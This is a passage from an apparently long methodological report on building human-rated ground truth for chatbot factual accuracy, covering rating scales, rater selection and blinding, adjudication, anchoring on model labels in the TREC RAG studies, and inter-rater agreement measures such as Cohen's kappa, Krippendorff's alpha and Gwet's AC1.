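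In his doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), Soprano draws these experiments together and concludes that the choice of scale does not significantly affect the quality of the judgments, and that fine distinctions at the false end may mean little to non-experts. The conclusion about fine distinctions has good support, because the same confusion appeared in both studies that used PolitiFact's labels. The conclusion about the choice of scale is less secure, because these raters agreed so little that a real difference between scales could easily go unnoticed. Soprano also acknowledges that five or ten workers per statement may be too few for strong statistical power.

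### Does the range of numbers matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater scored every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and the students' sessions for the same material were about a week or more apart. Because raters could use fractions, such as 3.5, on every range, the experiment tested the numbers at the ends of the scale rather than the number of levels.

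The table shows how closely the students' average scores matched the models', measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
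| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (general chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The students and the models matched most closely on the 0–5 range, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The match was weakest overall on 0–10, although that range was the best for MT-Bench. The match varied far more between benchmarks than between ranges. The overall differences between ranges were also small in practical terms, as the average gap between the students and the models was 11.1% of the range on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10.

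Li and colleagues suggest that changing the range changes how raters translate their opinions into numbers, but they did not test this explanation. Much of the weakness of 0–10 may instead come from a few of the raters. In their results, the match with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10 for the six men, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the six women. The men also agreed less with one another on 0–10, while the women's agreement hardly changed.

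TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is the closest of the six to factual reliability. Agreement between people and models was again highest on the 0–5 scale, but with only 25 items, the 95% confidence interval around 0.565 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The comparison between scales is somewhat more precise than this interval implies, because they were tested on the same items. Close agreement also isn't evidence that the people or the models rated correctly.

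One TruthfulQA answer named Michael Cunningham as the author of the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". The models gave it 0 out of 5, and the students averaged 3.07. Either Cunningham wrote the line or he didn't, so the students' score probably reflects doubt rather than partial truth. The instructions let raters use fractions to express uncertainty. A scale for factual reliability shouldn't allow this, because a middle grade could then mean either that the answer is partly wrong or that the rater was unsure.

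### From these studies to chatbot answers

None of this evidence can show that five levels are better than four or six for chatbot answers. A political statement is usually one or two sentences long, and a fact-checker's verdict may depend on what the statement leaves out or implies. A chatbot answer can contain dozens of claims, some of which matter much more than others. The crowd workers were not specialists, and a cardiologist grading answers about heart disease may be able to make distinctions that they couldn't. The grading-range experiment mostly concerned qualities other than factual reliability, such as toxicity and the similarity of sentences.

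The number of levels should depend on how many distinctions the level descriptions can explain. The illustrative scale has five levels because raters use four questions to separate them: whether the direct answer is completely wrong, whether it is partly wrong, whether a supporting claim is materially wrong, and whether there is any minor error. A sixth level would need a fifth question that raters could answer consistently. A slider from 0 to 100 usually gives raters no rule for any of the hundred boundaries between scores.

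### Finding a redundant level

If raters rarely use a level, it may be redundant, or the sample may have few answers that belong there. If 2% of answers deserve a 0, a random pilot of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing none. The level for invented answers may be the rarest and the most important. It's therefore best to add answers with known errors to the pilot, so that every level has a fair chance of use.

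A level may also be redundant if it is never the most likely grade, whatever the answer's quality. To check this, a developer can sort answers into bands by quality and count how often each grade appears in each band. The developer has to measure quality independently of those grades, for example by averaging the grades from a separate group of raters. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern.

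| Quality of answers | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 70 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Poor | 38 | 27 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Middling | 8 | 17 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Good | 2 | 4 | 22 | 52 | 20 |
| Very good | 1 | 1 | 6 | 22 | 70 |

Raters give a 1 fairly often, but it is not the most common grade in any quality band. As quality rises, the most common grade goes straight from 0 to 2. This suggests that raters have no clear idea of what a 1 is for. The level may still be useful, because answers graded 1 are better on average than those graded 0. Wide bands can also hide a narrow range in which 1 is the most likely grade, so the count is worth repeating with more answers and narrower bands.

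### When to merge levels

Merging two levels cannot lower the percentage of answers on which raters agree, because grades that matched before will still match. But merging can lower kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the reasons that forecasters gave for their predictions. The average kappa across 850 pairs of raters fell from 0.24 on a five-point scale to 0.20 when the points were merged into three levels (1–2, 3 and 4–5).

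Merging two levels can raise agreement but lower kappa. Suppose two raters each give 50 of 100 answers a 4, 30 a 3 and 20 a 2, and they agree on 70. In 12 cases one rater gives a 4 and the other a 3. Chance would produce 30 such cases, so the raters are fairly good at telling the two levels apart. Merging these levels raises agreement to 82%, but the agreement expected by chance rises from 38% to 68%, and kappa falls from 0.52 to 0.44. Merging raises kappa only if raters confuse the two levels more, relative to chance, than they confuse levels in general.

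Even if merging two levels would raise kappa, the merged level should have a clear meaning. On the illustrative scale, levels 0 and 1 could become "the direct answer is at least partly wrong". Merging levels 1 and 2 would be a mistake, because readers could no longer tell whether the direct answer was right. If raters often confuse levels 1 and 2, the level descriptions need revising.

The developer should use pilot data to decide which levels to merge, before comparing any chatbots. A five-level scale allows 14 ways to merge neighboring levels, and someone who tries them all on the final results can probably find one that makes a favorite chatbot look better.

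Giving raters fewer levels can also produce different results from merging their grades afterwards. In the first study by Roitero and colleagues, average scores leaned toward the false end on the three-level scale and toward the true end on the six- and 101-level scales. A developer who wants to switch to a shorter scale should therefore have raters grade the same answers on both scales.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes a check for scores from language models that would also work here. The check converts both sets of scores to a range from 0 to 1, divides the range into thirds, and counts how many texts move to a different third. On the illustrative scale, the thirds would be grades 0 and 1, grade 2, and grades 3 and 4. If many answers move, results from the two forms aren't comparable. Whichever form the developer chooses, the original grades are worth keeping, because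 splitting a merged grade would require rating the answers again.

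## Where does the human-rated ground truth come from?

The ground truth is a set of answers that people have checked and graded. Developers compare other raters, revised versions of the scale and any language model that applies it against this set. Producing the ground truth takes seven steps: sample the answers, choose raters, specify what evidence they may use and its date, train the raters, hide which chatbot wrote each answer, collect independent grades, and adjudicate, which means settling disagreements to reach one final grade.

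### Sampling answers so that every level occurs

A random sample shows how often each grade occurs in practice, but it may contain very few bad answers. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put about 3,100 questions on politics and current events to four chatbots and used a language model to check the claims. The average share of false claims in an answer ranged from 0.85% for GPT-5.5 to 4.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. At the lower rate, a random sample of 300 claims would contain two or three false ones, too few to show whether raters can spot them. Wilde and colleagues therefore gave their human experts a sample of about 300 claims, of which 20% were unsupported.

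*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a human check of 300 claims, spread evenly over the verdicts of automatic checkers. Such a sample no longer resembles ordinary answers, and the paper warns that agreement on it is not the same as agreement on all claims.

The usual remedy is to weight each group by its real size. For *VersionRAG* (2025), a system that answers questions about documents with several versions, people checked 306 of 17,377 answers, drawn from groups defined by the verdicts of two automatic checks. After weighting, the main automatic judge's estimated error rate was 2.5% among the answers it accepted and 5.5% among those it rejected.

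### Raters with the right knowledge

Raters need to know the subject, but this doesn't guarantee accurate grades. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each had published in the field as a first author and chose the three reports they felt most confident about from a set of six. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences that the researchers had made false, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right.

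The result mainly shows that experts can miss many errors in their own field when the text is long and the evidence is scattered over several papers. Their error rate on ordinary claims could differ from 40%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%.

In the study by Wilde and colleagues, subject specialists graded the answers, while senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set the standards and settled disputes. Many studies give much less detail about their raters. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found that only 70.8% of the studies reported how many people had evaluated the answers.

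Training works best on answers that won't be in the final sample. When Wilde and colleagues revised their instructions for classifying the sources that chatbots cite, agreement on the practice set (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Experts who had not helped write the instructions then reached 0.83 on new material, so the improvement wasn't limited to people who had discussed the examples. Checking facts is harder than classifying sources, however, and alpha for whether claims were true was 0.47 on the practice set and 0.39 on the new material.

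### Fixing the evidence and its date

Raters can compare an answer with a prepared reference answer, with the source the chatbot cites, or with whatever they find through open research.

Grading against a prepared answer is quick and consistent, as the high agreement on HalluScore showed, but raters may penalize a true claim because the reference leaves it out. Checking the cited source is also fairly quick, but it measures faithfulness to that source, so Copilot's outdated figure for NATO's membership would pass. Open research comes closest to measuring factual reliability, but it is the slowest method, and two raters may find different evidence.

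Whichever method they use, raters need to know when the chatbot wrote each answer. Wilde and colleagues gave their raters this date so that they could judge the answer by the information available then.

Raters also need a rule for claims they can't settle. Wilde and colleagues told raters to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and to mark ambiguous claims "true". When Huang and colleagues scored automatic checkers, they grouped inconclusive claims with contradicted ones as "unsupported". A claim that nobody can confirm or refute would therefore count as "true" in the first study and "unsupported" in the second. On the illustrative scale, an answer whose grade depends on such a claim stays ungraded.

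### Comparing in both directions

Beck, Kuhner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI chatbots*, checked chatbot answers against a prepared reference for both errors and omissions. They asked two versions of ChatGPT for the key messages of five chapters of the European Resuscitation Council's 2021 guidelines. The council had published its own list of 172. ChatGPT-3.5 produced 60 statements, and the version of ChatGPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing produced 32.

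Two intensive care physicians who teach resuscitation compared the texts in both directions. They measured completeness by looking for each of the council's key messages in the chatbot's answer. They measured correctness by looking for each of the chatbot's statements in the key messages and, if necessary, in the full chapter. They chose this two-way comparison after practicing on two other chapters and noticing that the chatbots gave far fewer statements than the council.

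| | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 (Bing) |
|---|---|---|
| Key messages fully covered | 13 of 172 (8%) | 20 of 172 (12%) |
| Key messages partly covered | 36 (21%) | 20 (12%) |
| Key messages missing | 123 (72%) | 132 (77%) |
| Statements fully in line with the guidelines | 46 of 60 (77%) | 27 of 32 (84%) |

Most of what the chatbots wrote matched the guidelines, but they left out most of the guidelines' key points, so comparing the two in only one direction would be misleading.

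Only some of the statements that weren't fully in line with the guidelines were false. The physicians called seven of ChatGPT-3.5's statements inaccurate and one hallucinated, and they called one of ChatGPT-4's inaccurate. One of ChatGPT-3.5's inaccurate statements recommended 30 chest compressions to two breaths for adults and children, but the guidelines give this ratio only for adults. The other statements were too superficial or covered something that wasn't in that chapter or edition. If only inaccurate and hallucinated statements count as false, the error rate is 13% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 3% for ChatGPT-4, compared with 23% and 16% if all statements not fully in line are counted.

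### Hiding the chatbot's name

Raters who know that a chatbot wrote an answer, or which one did, may grade it according to their opinion of the technology. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for spotting bias in studies of medical chatbots, calls for hiding the source of each answer and checking whether this worked, because the style of an answer can give it away. Researchers can check by having raters guess the source after grading. If there are four chatbots and raters guess right much more than 25% of the time, the hiding has failed.

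*Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* reviewed 24 studies. Six clearly hid the source of the text from raters, four partly hid it, and 14 either did not hide it or did not report whether they did.

Raters also shouldn't see each other's grades, or a model's, before they have recorded their own.

### From several grades to one

Majority vote is the simplest way to settle disagreements, but it can discard the grade of the only rater who noticed an error. Suppose two raters give an answer a 4 without opening the source it cites, and a third gives it a 2 after finding that the source doesn't exist. The majority grade would wrongly be 4.

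A majority label can also obscure disagreement among raters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five people label quotes from conversations about COVID-19 vaccines by theme, without seeing GPT-4's labels for the same quotes. About 40% of GPT-4's labels matched those chosen by at least three of the five people, and only 8% matched those chosen by all five. Roughly four-fifths of the majority labels that GPT-4 matched were therefore not unanimous.

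The median, or middle grade, suits an ordinal scale, but it would also be 4 for the answer with the invented source. With an even number of raters, the median can be a grade that nobody chose. If two raters give a 4 and two give a 2, the median is 3, which means "only minor errors", although two raters found no errors and two found a material one.

In a discussion, the person who opened the source can show it to the others. Beck and colleagues settled their disagreements this way. In *Peerify* (2026), a test of systems that verify claims in peer reviews, two annotators needed discussion mainly to decide what counted as partial support. But the agreed grade doesn't show whether the evidence changed someone's mind or they gave in to a more confident colleague.

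A senior expert can apply one standard to every dispute, but the ground truth then reflects that person's strictness. Wilde and colleagues relied on senior experts because their specialists agreed so little about which claims were true. Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, specialists could reasonably differ on whether there was enough evidence that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure.

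For the illustrative scale, a sensible procedure is for raters to record the claim and the evidence that decided each grade, discuss their differences, and send any they can't resolve to a senior expert. The original grades are worth keeping because the final grade doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. None of these methods catches an error that every rater missed.

### The TREC 2024 support study

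The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search technology. In 2024 it included systems that find documents and write answers that cite them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared judgments by humans and by OpenAI's GPT-4o of whether the citations supported the answers.

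The study covered 45 submissions and 36 topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. The rating unit was a sentence paired with the first passage it cited, and there were three levels:

- **Full support:** the passage supports all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it.

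The grades measure whether the cited source supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A sentence without a citation automatically counted as having no support. To cover more topics, the organizers checked only the first citation in each sentence, so a sentence could get "no support" even if its second citation fully supported it.

NIST trained the human judges, who made 10,907 judgments in all. They graded 22 topics from scratch, and for the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's labels and could correct them.

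| | Human, from scratch | GPT-4o, same sentences | Human, correcting GPT-4o | GPT-4o, same sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 6,742 | 6,742 | 4,165 | 4,165 |
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 31.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% | 30.7% | 19.0% |

The human judges and GPT-4o gave exactly the same label to 56% of sentences when the humans graded from scratch, and to 72% when they corrected GPT-4o's label.

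### Anchoring or accuracy?

The rise to 72% could mean that GPT-4o's labels helped people notice things they would have missed. It could also come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the judges had copied GPT-4o's label for 36% of the sentences and graded the rest as before, the match would have risen from 56% to 72% without anyone reading more carefully. The two conditions also used different topics, so some of the rise may have come from easier sentences.

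Judges appear to have corrected obvious mistakes but let closer calls stand. Sentences that GPT-4o rated fully supported and the human judge rated unsupported made up 5.9% of the total in the first condition and 6.3% in the second. The better match therefore came from a drop in other, mostly smaller, disagreements.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is stronger evidence of anchoring, because different groups labeled the same 200 quotes with and without suggestions. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, the share of its labels that a majority also chose rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen. People weren't faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

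Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to score GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the higher score came entirely from the change in the ground truth. However, the task was subjective and the raters were crowd workers. Experts who can look up the facts may be harder to sway.

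The specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues did benefit from a model's help. After grading on their own, they saw an AI system's verdict and evidence, and could revise their grade. Over three rounds with increasingly capable systems, their accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. In the first round, the specialists were initially wrong and the system was right on 28% of the tests, and they accepted its correction in four-fifths of these cases. On another 16% of the tests, they were initially right and the system was wrong, and they changed their grade to match the system's about one time in six.

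These specialists had already committed to a grade and saw reasons instead of a bare label, and both probably protect against anchoring. No comparison group rechecked the claims without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. Raters who use a model should grade each claim before seeing the model's evidence and again afterward, and keep both grades.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

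To find out who was right in the TREC study, Thakur and colleagues took a random sample of up to 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all. A new human judge graded them from scratch.

| The new judge agreed with | Topics graded from scratch | Topics where judges corrected GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original human judge | 31% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Some of the original judges' errors came from careless reading, such as overlooking supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, a judge chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, even though the passage gave both ages. Judges also sometimes marked sentences as fully supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, perhaps because they relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made mistakes too, such as treating police and security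 specialists as the same thing.

The original human judges and GPT-4o disagreed on 44% of the sentences that the humans graded from scratch. In these disagreements, the new judge rejected the human label 69% of the time and GPT-4o's label 49% of the time. If the new judge was always right, the humans mislabeled at least 30% of all the sentences they graded from scratch, and GPT-4o mislabeled at least 22%. These estimates are rough because the sample didn't weight the topics properly and the new judge could also be wrong.

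The new judge may also have been more lenient. In the 537 disputed cases, this judge rated 50% of the sentences as fully supported, while the original judges rated 47% as having no support. When GPT-4o and the original judges disagreed, GPT-4o usually gave the higher support rating, so a lenient judge would agree with it more often even without reading more carefully. The re-judging is good evidence that the human labels contain many errors or inconsistencies, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge.

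### Auditing the ground truth

Errors in the ground truth distort the scores of raters that developers compare with it. If 10% of the final grades are wrong, a perfect rater scores 90%, while a rater who makes the same mistakes scores 100%.

Huang and colleagues found signs of this problem in older collections of labeled claims. Their automatic checker matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims. After they examined the mismatches and set aside those they attributed to labeling errors or ambiguous claims, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7%. But this kind of audit can only raise the score, because it leaves out cases where the checker and the label agree but are both wrong.

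Wilde and colleagues also reviewed only disputed claims. Senior fact-checkers looked at more than 200 that experts had marked true and the model judge had marked false. In 60% of these, the model was right or the claim was ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Because the 60% combines errors with ambiguous claims, it doesn't show how many of the experts' labels were wrong.

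A better audit takes a random sample of final grades, including unanimous ones, and has a new rater regrade the answers without seeing the earlier grades or the chatbot's name. Answers with planted errors can show how many errors this rater misses. The developer can then publish an estimated error rate with the ground truth and date each corrected version.

Repeated checks needn't double the time experts spend. Huang and colleagues used more than 400 hours of expert time in total. On their main test set, the first round of grading took about two-thirds of the experts' time and the three later rounds took the rest, because each round had fewer disputes than the last.

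### What TREC changed in 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) kept the three levels of support, the training by NIST and the rule of checking only the first citation. The questions were longer, with several sentences describing what the user wanted to know. Human judges graded support separately from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead of correcting a model's labels, so those labels could no longer anchor their judgments.

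On a measure that counts partial support as half, the model again gave nearly every submission a higher score than the human judges did. The top submission scored 0.95 with the model and 0.84 with the judges.

Another TREC 2025 evaluation used a model to fill gaps in the human grades. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), GPT-5 Mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 judgments needed on whether citations supported sentences. The organizers say they still need to check how reliable the labels are, so it would be wrong to call the whole set human-rated yet.

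### How many raters and answers?

The number of raters needed depends on how consistent single ratings are. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings by AI models, uses a version of the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate this number. If *r* is the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same item, the number of raters needed for their average to reach a consistency of 0.75 is 3(1 − *r*)/*r*, rounded up. This is two raters for an *r* of 0.6, five for 0.39, and 12 for 0.2. For a consistency of 0.9, the 3 becomes a 9, so an *r* of 0.6 requires six raters instead of two.

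The formula may be too optimistic if the same people rate many answers, because a strict rater is strict every time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for such habits when estimating how many raters are needed to compare models. The best number rose from 40 to 100 per item in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another, on toxic language. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with a fixed budget, collecting more ratings on fewer items can make comparisons more reproducible.

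Checking facts probably needs fewer raters than judging toxicity, since one person with decisive evidence can settle whether a claim is true. Two or three independent raters and an adjudicator seem a reasonable start, and a pilot can show whether that is enough.

The number of answers that need rating depends on how common the rarest level is. Suppose 2% of answers deserve a 0 on the illustrative scale, and a developer wants to know how often a single rater recognizes them. If the true rate is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 62 such answers. Finding that many in a random sample would take about 3,100 answers. If three raters each spent ten minutes on every answer, the grading would take about 1,550 hours in total.

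A quick first check can reduce the number of answers that raters have to grade. Suppose the developer collects 4,000 answers, of which 80 deserve a 0, and the check flags 400 as suspicious, including 64 of the 80. The raters grade all the flagged answers and a random 200 of the other 3,600, without knowing which were flagged. Grading these 600 answers takes 300 hours. Each of the 200 represents 18 unflagged answers, so if one of them gets a 0, the estimated number of 0s is 64 + 18 = 82, close to the true 80.

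The estimate is not very stable, because finding no 0s among the 200 would give a total of 64 and finding two would give 100. The flagged answers may also contain the most obvious errors, so raters may recognize those 0s more often than typical ones. Grading more of the unflagged answers helps with both problems but takes more of the raters' time.

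## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure of rating consistency is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two raters independently give the same grade. It doesn't correct for raters matching by luck, and it counts a small disagreement, such as a 3 and a 4 on the illustrative scale, the same as a large one, such as a 0 and a 4.

Most of the alternatives correct for luck with the same formula:

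(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is the agreement the raters achieved, and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate *E* and whether they count near misses as partial agreement.

### One table, four results

In the part of the TREC 2024 study where people graded from scratch, human judges and GPT-4o both assessed how well citations supported 6,742 sentences. The table shows the percentage of sentences that received each combination of grades.

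| Human grade | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

Thakur and colleagues give values for five of the nine combinations in their text. The other four (8.9, 1.5, 9.8 and 2.8) can be calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

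Percent agreement is the sum of the diagonal, 30.4 + 11.9 + 13.7, or 56%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, *E*, which is how often two raters would match if each kept their own totals for each grade but assigned the grades without regard to the sentence. *E* is found by multiplying the two raters' shares for each level and adding the results: (0.408 × 0.461) + (0.245 × 0.359) + (0.347 × 0.180) = 0.339. Kappa is then (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339), or about 0.33, which means the raters' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

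Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, depending on how far apart the grades are. On a scale with *k* levels, two grades that are *d* levels apart get a credit of 1 − *d*/(*k* − 1) with linear weights and 1 − *d*²/(*k* − 1)² with quadratic weights. With three levels, neighboring grades get 0.5 or 0.75, respectively, and grades at opposite ends get 0. *A* is then the average credit for the raters' grades, and *E* is the average credit expected by chance.

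| | *A* | *E* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.560 | 0.339 | 0.33 |
| Linear weights | 0.743 | 0.553 | 0.43 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.835 | 0.660 | 0.51 |

The weighted figures are higher because the human judges and GPT-4o rarely chose opposite ends of the scale. One chose "full" and the other "none" for 7.4% of sentences, compared with 23.3% expected by chance. They differed by one level on 36.6% of sentences, much closer to the 42.8% expected by chance.

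Quadratic weights can give a lower kappa than linear weights. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests a system for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators had a kappa of 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights on one measure. Quadratic weights penalize large disagreements more heavily, so a few large disagreements can lower kappa.

Both kinds of weights also treat the levels as equally spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. On the illustrative scale, a dispute over whether the direct answer is right (a 1 or a 2) would count the same as a dispute over a minor date (a 3 or a 4). A developer can choose different weights before the grades come in, but it may be simpler to report weighted kappa along with how often the raters agreed that the direct answer was right.

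A kappa also depends on which items the raters saw. Thakur and colleagues had a new judge reassess sentences on which GPT-4o and the original human judges had disagreed. For the topics that people had graded from scratch, kappa was 0.29 between the new judge and GPT-4o, and −0.03 between the new judge and the original judges. The new judge could match at most one of the two earlier judgments on each sentence, so neither figure is comparable with the 0.33 for all sentences.

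### Many raters and missing grades

Cohen's kappa works for two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two by comparing their grades in pairs. If three raters give an answer a 4, a 4 and a 3, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the answer's agreement score is 1/3. If *m* of *r* raters choose a level, that level contributes *m*(*m* − 1) / (*r*(*r* − 1)) to the answer's agreement score. The observed agreement, *A*, is the average of these scores over all answers. The agreement expected by chance, *E*, is the sum of the squares of each level's share of all the grades.

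Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the levels and needs the same number of grades for every answer. With two raters, it differs slightly from Cohen's kappa because it pools the raters' totals. Fleiss' kappa for the TREC table is 0.32.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed part compares every pair of grades given to the same answer, weighted so that each answer counts in proportion to its number of grades. An answer with only one grade has no pairs, so it is excluded. Alpha can therefore handle missing grades, which are common when a large team divides up the work.

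The developer also chooses how alpha measures the distance between two grades. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For numbers, the distance is the squared difference. For ordinal levels, the formula counts the grades given between the two levels, adds half of those given at each of the two, and squares the total. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with four raters and 12 items, in which 7 of the 48 possible grades are missing. The grades include 9 ones, 13 twos and 10 threes, so the ordinal distance from 1 to 3 before squaring is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5. The same grades produce an alpha of 0.743 as unordered categories, 0.815 as ordinal levels and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers, so an alpha is hard to interpret unless the report states which distance it used.

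The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different way to calculate chance agreement. If π is the share of all grades at a given level, his coefficient AC1 uses

*E* = (sum of π(1 − π) over all levels) / (*k* − 1)

AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordinal scales. It gives near misses the same credits as weighted kappa does, and multiplies this *E* by the sum of the credits in the full *k*-by-*k* table, divided by *k*. For the TREC table, AC1 is 0.35 and AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.53, close to the kappas of 0.33 and 0.51. Gwet's coefficients differ little from kappa when the grades are well spread.

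The last common measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which treats grades as numbers. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) list the ICC, Krippendorff's alpha and AC2 as suitable for ordinal grades from more than two raters. They warn against using Fleiss' kappa for ordinal or incomplete data.

| Measure | Raters | Missing grades | Order of levels |
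|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Leaves the answer out | Ignored |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Leaves the answer out | Ignored |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Leaves the answer out | Used |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Needs a full set | Ignored |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Allowed | Used in the ordinal version |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Allowed in extended versions | Used by AC2 only |
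| ICC | Two or more | Standard formulas need a full set | Levels count as evenly spaced |

For the illustrative scale, weighted kappa is a reasonable choice when the same two people grade every answer, and ordinal alpha is reasonable when a larger team divides the answers among its members. The code N for "no answer" is not ranked with the grades, so agreement on it needs to be measured separately.

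### When nearly every answer is accurate

Suppose two raters grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 90, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the answers, which looks good.

Each rater passes 95% of the answers, so chance agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Observed agreement is 0.900, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. For AC1 with two levels, chance agreement *E* is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so the coefficient is (0.900 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89, which indicates high agreement on the same grades.

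This situation is common in tests of chatbots, because better chatbots make fewer errors for raters to agree on. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses language models to find reports of AI harms on social media, had two annotators check samples of the models' output. The annotators judged the vast majority of it correct, and some of the kappas were exactly 0, which happens whenever one annotator marks everything correct, however often the other agrees. In *From Judgments to Issues*, both weighted kappas for the form of the summaries were −0.11, although the annotators gave identical grades 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. Both papers therefore also report one of Gwet's coefficients. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa and alpha for much the same reason.

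Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement. Raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and they guess on only some answers. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, but Gwet reasons that guessing would push the grades toward an even split, so very uneven grades suggest that raters rarely guessed. He estimates the frequency of guessing as 4π(1 − π), where π is the share of passes. A guess between two levels matches the other rater's grade half the time, so the *E* in AC1 is half that estimate.

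Gwet also shows that kappa can change even when the raters' skill stays the same. The table applies his model to two raters who each judge 95% of good answers and 95% of bad answers correctly, and whose mistakes are independent. They agree on 90.5% of answers regardless of what share are bad.

| Bad answers | Kappa | AC1 | Share of a rater's fails that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
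| 10% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.89 | 28% |

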